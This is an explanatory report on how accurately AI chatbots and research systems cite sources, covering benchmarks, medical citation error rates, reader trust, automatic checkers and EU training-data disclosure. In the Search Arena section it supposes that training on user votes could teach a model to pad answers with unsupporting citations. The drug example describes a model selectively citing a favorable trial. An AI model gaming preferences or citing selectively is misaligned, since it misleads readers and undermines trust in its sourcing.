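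Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a series of tests that should track products over time. Its staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as reliable, but the chatbots as inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. An audit on a single day could therefore make a product look better or worse than it usually is.

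The most recent models appear in a benchmark, not a product audit. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models images of PDF pages, from documents that averaged about 40 pages, and asked 1,897 questions. Models had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around each piece of evidence. A model passed a question if an AI judge gave its answer at least 4 out of 5 and its boxes either scored at least 4 out of 5 for relevance or covered at least 60% of the essential evidence.

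| Model | Average answer score | Passed, one document | Passed, several documents but one needed | Passed, several documents needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% | 79.7% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 61.7% | 56.9% | 55.1% |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 51.9% | 33.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 20.2% | 18.5% | 9.8% |

Overall, GPT-5.4 passed 59.0% of the questions. Its answer score of 87.1 is an average that includes partial marks, so the 28-point difference is not the share of answers that were right but badly cited. If half of a model's answers got 5 out of 5 and half got 3, its average would be 80 out of 100, but only half of its answers could pass. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), which reuses these questions, defines a more suitable measure, the share of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate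 evidence.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the failures by cause. Depending on the model, 35–52% of failures came from boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong element, and only 1–5% from boxes that were slightly off. By elimination, most of the rest were wrong answers. But a misplaced box doesn't prove that the model chose the wrong evidence. In one example, a Qwen model answered correctly but some of its boxes were blank, which could mean that it had located the evidence but couldn't give its coordinates. A test that lets models cite in words would help separate errors in choosing evidence from errors in giving coordinates.

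The last two columns of the table come closest to isolating synthesis, since the model receives several documents in both but has to combine them only in the second. Eighteen of the 20 models passed fewer questions when they needed more than one document. The drop was 8.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 1.8 for GPT-5.4, and Seed2.0-Pro improved slightly. Some of the drop comes from worse answers rather than worse citations, since Gemini's average answer score also fell, from 88.0 to 82.8. The two sets also contain different questions. Still, for the strongest models, the drop from combining documents was much smaller than the gap between models. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus had almost the same answer score, but their overall pass rates were 59.0% and 17.5%.

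These tests all cover fairly short answers. The evidence on long reports from deep research systems still comes mainly from experiments such as Onweller and colleagues', in which support fell as models made more searches.

### How often human authors cite wrongly

These error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how well people do. Medical researchers have studied this for decades by checking the references in published papers. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), Hannah Jergas and Christopher Baethge pooled 28 such studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations, meaning any statements that cite a source, were wrong in some way. About 11.9% had major errors, such as citing a source that didn't support the statement or contradicted it. Their update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), covered 46 studies and about 32,000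 quotations. It put the total at 16.9% and major errors at 8.0%, with no clear improvement over the years.

Citation precision is the product-audit figure closest to the human error rates. About a quarter of the citations that Liu and colleagues checked in 2023 failed to support their sentence, which is worse than the newer human estimate and about the same as the older one. But the studies count errors differently. The medical reviews include small slips in detail, while Liu and colleagues' annotators accepted a citation that only partly supported its sentence if the other citations supplied the rest. The medical reviews also check only statements that have a reference, so they have no equivalent of citation recall. They count no error when an author leaves a doubtful claim uncited, whereas an AI product's recall score falls even when it leaves common knowledge uncited.

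Whole-answer ratings are harder still to compare. Suppose a passage by a medical author contains ten citations, each with an 8% chance of a major error. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. A journalist who rated that passage as a whole might well record a significant sourcing problem. The EBU and BBC's 31%, a share of answers, therefore can't be compared directly with the reviews' 8%, a share of citations.

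A fair comparison of people and machines needs the same questions and the same scoring for both. The OpenScholar study came closer to that, and its system reportedly cited as accurately as the experts. Human authors get a noticeable share of citations wrong, even though they can keep notes on what they read and reopen a paper before citing it. A similar error rate in an AI product is therefore weak evidence of a limit specific to language models.

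## What this means for people who check model claims

A reader may want to know whether a model's claim is true, a developer may want to know why the model made it, and a publisher or auditor may want to know whose documents went into the model. A correct citation is enough only for the reader's purpose, and only if someone looks at the source.

### One claim, three kinds of check

Suppose a company sells drug A to treat high blood pressure, and most of a model's training text about the drug came from the company's marketing. A patient asks the model how to treat high blood pressure. The model searches the web, writes "In a trial of 800 patients, drug A lowered blood pressure more than a placebo did", and cites the trial report. The claim is true, and the report supports it.

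The patient can check this sentence with corroborative attribution alone, whatever caused the model to write it, but still has to judge whether the report is reliable. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that even a correctly cited passage can be false, or misleading without its context.

A developer who notices that the model keeps recommending drug A needs contributive attribution. The model may have favored the drug because of marketing pages in its training data and then found a report to match, which would be post-rationalization. The cause matters because the same pages could also lead the model to play down side effects or leave out cheaper drugs, and checking the sentence about the trial would not reveal that. Retraining without the marketing pages would test the explanation. Influence estimates take less compute, but they are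 better at finding relevant groups of documents than at proving what any of them caused.

A medical publisher that wants payment, or an auditor looking for commercial bias, needs to know which documents the developer trained on and who owns them. Influence scores can't show whether the developer had a license. A complete list of documents and licenses would, but it wouldn't show whether marketing material affected a particular answer. Paying publishers according to their influence would require both the list and much better estimates of influence than researchers have now.

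### Whether readers look at the sources

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had about 300 people each ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group's answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that a search engine had found for the text of the answer, while others saw random links from other people's questions.

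Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The paper reports that even random citations increased trust, but its figures give little support for this. After adjusting for demographic differences, search-engine links raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations. Random links scored 0.27 points lower than search-engine links, so they raised trust by about 0.13 points. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a standard error of 0.1 for that increase, so it could easily be chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

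It is more worrying that participants rarely checked the citations. They could see a link's address by hovering over it, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. Some probably looked only at the address, so they may have read the sources for even fewer answers. But they had little reason to be careful, since they received two dollars for about 17 minutes' work and nothing depended on the answers. Someone choosing a medical treatment might check more often.

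People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Those who checked a random link didn't trust later answers any less.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analyzed more than 12,000 votes from a website where users compare answers by two anonymous models with web search. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, a language model also labeled whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The researchers then estimated how each kind of citation related to users' votes:

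log odds of preferring answer 1 = difference in the models' general strength + β × difference in number of citations

If two models are otherwise equal, a one-unit difference in supporting or irrelevant citations, on a normalized scale, raises the chance of winning the vote from 50% to about 57% (estimated β was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones). Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

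These are correlations, and answers with more citations may differ in other ways that users like. The "irrelevant" label also covers some synthesis. The labeling model compared each claim with one page at a time, so it could label both sources for George Harrison's age as irrelevant. Miroyan and colleagues found that some citations labeled irrelevant were attached to inferences that went slightly beyond the source. Still, there is no sign in the votes that users reward correct citations more than irrelevant ones. Training a model on such votes could teach it to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

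### How reliable automatic checkers are

Software can open every cited source, including those that readers don't. In *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 judged citations from Microsoft's Bing search with about 85% accuracy. But GPT-4 also generated Bing's answers, which the paper cautions could have biased the result. A checking model that has learned the same errors as the writing model may accept them. *AttributionBench* (2024) still found automatic checking very challenging, even for GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task.

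Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 13 checkers on examples from 14 datasets. Each checker had to decide whether a document supported a statement. The scores below average the F1 for supported and unsupported statements, with 100 as a perfect score:

| Checker | 11 general datasets | Scientific claims (SciFact) | Claims needing several facts (Hover) | Tables and other complex material (CoverBench) |
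|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.7 | 89.8 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 81.1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 |

MiniCheck, a small model built for checking, did much worse when a claim needed several facts. But o1 scored almost the same on those claims as on the general datasets, so combining facts doesn't necessarily make a strong checker much less accurate. o1 was weakest on CoverBench, where the evidence includes financial tables and structured data.

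Training a model on claims that draw on several documents also helped. Seo and colleagues built ClearCheck by training a small Llama model on synthetic claims of this kind. They made some of the unsupported examples by removing part of the evidence, much like asking whether Harrison was 25 while showing only the album's release date. ClearCheck scored 5.4 points higher on Hover and 7.5 points higher on CoverBench than the same model trained without these claims.

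Part of the remaining error comes from the tests themselves. Of the original 1,749 examples, 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After the researchers corrected or removed these, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among the models they compared. One ambiguous example used the nickname "Red Devils" for the football club Manchester United, so whether a reader thinks the document supports the statement may depend on knowing the nickname. The two best models gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. When two annotators reviewed 344 examples that the models had disputed, they initially agreed on just 52.4%.

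In 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Hirsch and colleagues, automatic judges still disagreed with people in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. Today's leading models are far stronger than o1 and probably check claims better, but they can't settle cases where people disagree about what counts as support.

An imperfect checker can still save a lot of work. Suppose a report has 100 cited claims, ten of them unsupported, and a checker judges both kinds correctly 90% of the time. It would flag nine of the unsupported claims and nine of the 90 supported ones, so half of its warnings would be false alarms. But a person who read the sources for only those 18 claims would find nine of the ten unsupported ones.

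### Checking a claim premise by premise

A claim that joins several sources is harder to check because no single page contains it. The reader has to find each fact, remember it while opening the next page, and then decide whether the conclusion follows. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, annotators took longer to verify sentences as the answers became less like direct quotation.

One solution is to split the claim into premises and an inference. For "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out", the parts are:

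| Part | Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | Harrison was born on 25 February 1943. | Read document A |
| Second premise | *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968. | Read document B |
| Inference | If both premises are true, he was 25 when it came out. | Calculate: 1968 − 1943 = 25, and his birthday had already passed by November |

The person checking the inference assumes the premises are true and asks only whether the conclusion follows. That step needs no sources, and in this case a simple program could do it. It can also catch mistakes that a search for matching facts would miss. For example, if document B gave only the year, 1968, both dates would match their sources, but the conclusion wouldn't follow, because Harrison was 24 until late February of that year.

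Splitting a claim can also reveal unstated premises. The calculation works only if both documents are about the same George Harrison. In the football example, "Red Devils is a nickname for Manchester United" could be listed as a premise with its own source, so the verdict would no longer depend on what the checker knows.

The chance that a conclusion is wrong is at most the sum of the chances that each of its parts is wrong. If a claim relies on two dates, each with a 2% chance of being wrong after checking, and an inference with a 1% chance, the risk for the whole claim is at most 5%. This holds even if the errors are related. But with 20 premises at 2% each, the limit is 40% before counting the inference. A conclusion that draws on many sources therefore needs either very reliable premises or some other evidence that it is right.

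Spelling out the steps doesn't necessarily make a checker more accurate. Seo and colleagues found that ClearCheck did equally well whether it wrote out its reasoning or gave only a verdict, though the written reasoning let people see where it had gone wrong. That test didn't check each premise separately, so it doesn't show how much the full procedure would help. The procedure could also introduce errors if the program that splits claims drops an important qualification, such as "in adults".

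Some claims don't split into a few premises. To check that *Wonderwall Music* was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles, someone needs a complete list of the members' solo albums to confirm that none of the others had released one earlier. "Most trials found that drug A works" is even harder to check, because the model may have missed or left out trials that found the opposite, even if every trial it cites supports the claim.

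### High-stakes answers

There is a serious case against using synthesized answers for medical, legal or similar decisions when attribution is weak. Published tests have found high error rates, including in the medical answers that *SourceCheckup* examined. A doctor who doesn't check every claim takes an unknown risk, but checking them all may take almost as long as reading the sources. A single answer also hides differences between sources, as Shah and Bender objected, while a list of search results at least shows who is making each claim.

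A claim's truth doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. A pharmacist can check a suggested dose against the official label without knowing why the model suggested it, and a program can check a mathematical proof wherever the idea came from. An independent check can be better evidence than the model's own citation, because the model may have picked a source that agreed with its claim.

The reply is convincing for separate facts that someone can look up in a trustworthy reference, but weaker when the answer depends on weighing a body of evidence. In the drug example, an independent check would confirm the sentence about the trial but leave the patient with a one-sided answer. To find out what was missing, a reviewer would have to search for the other trials and compare the drugs, which means redoing most of the synthesis. The check may also be less independent than it looks, because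 ten websites might all repeat one press release, or a model might have written some of them. The checker still needs to know where those pages got their information.

When an answer weighs evidence, reviewers would benefit from a log of what the system searched for, which pages it opened and which of those it left out of the answer. Ordinary software can keep this log without anyone having to work out what happened inside the model. A reviewer could then see that a system had found five trials of drug A and cited only the favorable one. The log wouldn't show how marketing in the training data influenced the model, but it would expose selective citation, which is one harmful effect of that influence.

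### What the EU's training summaries disclose

People outside a company can audit its training data only if the company discloses it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the minimum:

| Type of data | What the developer must disclose | What it can leave out |
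|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data of its kind | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licenses, and for what kinds of content | The rights holders and their works |
| Pages from its own web crawling | The domains in the top 10% by amount of content, or fewer for small companies | Other domains and individual pages |
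| User data | Which of its products the data came from | Individual conversations |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it, if they are on the market | The generated text |

The summary gives the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. It doesn't have to give the exact mix of sources or cover documents that a model retrieves while answering, although the European Commission acknowledges that these documents can strongly influence the output. The EU's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, but it won't check whether the company used a particular work.

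The list of domains also leaves out pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, because they count as part of a public dataset. It covers only pages that the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. The company that sells drug A could therefore have thousands of pages in the training data without its website appearing on the list. An auditor could look for the site in Common Crawl, but would need to know which version of the archive the developer used.

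Companies have disclosed less than the template calls for. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names Common Crawl as its only large public dataset and doesn't give the version. Where the template calls for a list of crawled domains, OpenAI gives categories such as academic repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". The summary does disclose that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generated some of the training data, but an auditor can't tell from it what sources those models drew on.

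OpenAI is not unusual. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most hadn't said which version of Common Crawl they used. The lab has since found 80 summaries, and its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 46 models that the lab believes should have one but don't. The tracker gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, while Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, gets an A and an A+.

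The grades come from a method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). One person scores a summary on up to 242 points, such as whether it names a dataset, and a second person reviews the scores. The method counts optional details as required, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke the law. Readers may also learn little from a summary with a high grade. The summary for Bria 3.2, an image model, got an A for usefulness, but the developer used only licensed data, and the template calls for very little information about such data.

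Disclosure may improve now that the Commission can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and soon used them to demand information from leading developers, including about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Models on the market before August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

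*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that more detailed lists wouldn't make companies accountable, because the lists don't explain why developers chose the data. Orr makes the same criticism of a California law that has required similar summaries since January 2026. In the drug example, a full list of websites could show that the model learned from the company's marketing, but not whether the developer's filters had favored polished commercial pages over hospital leaflets. An auditor would need the filtering rules to find that out, and a retraining experiment to learn whether the marketing had changed the model's answers.
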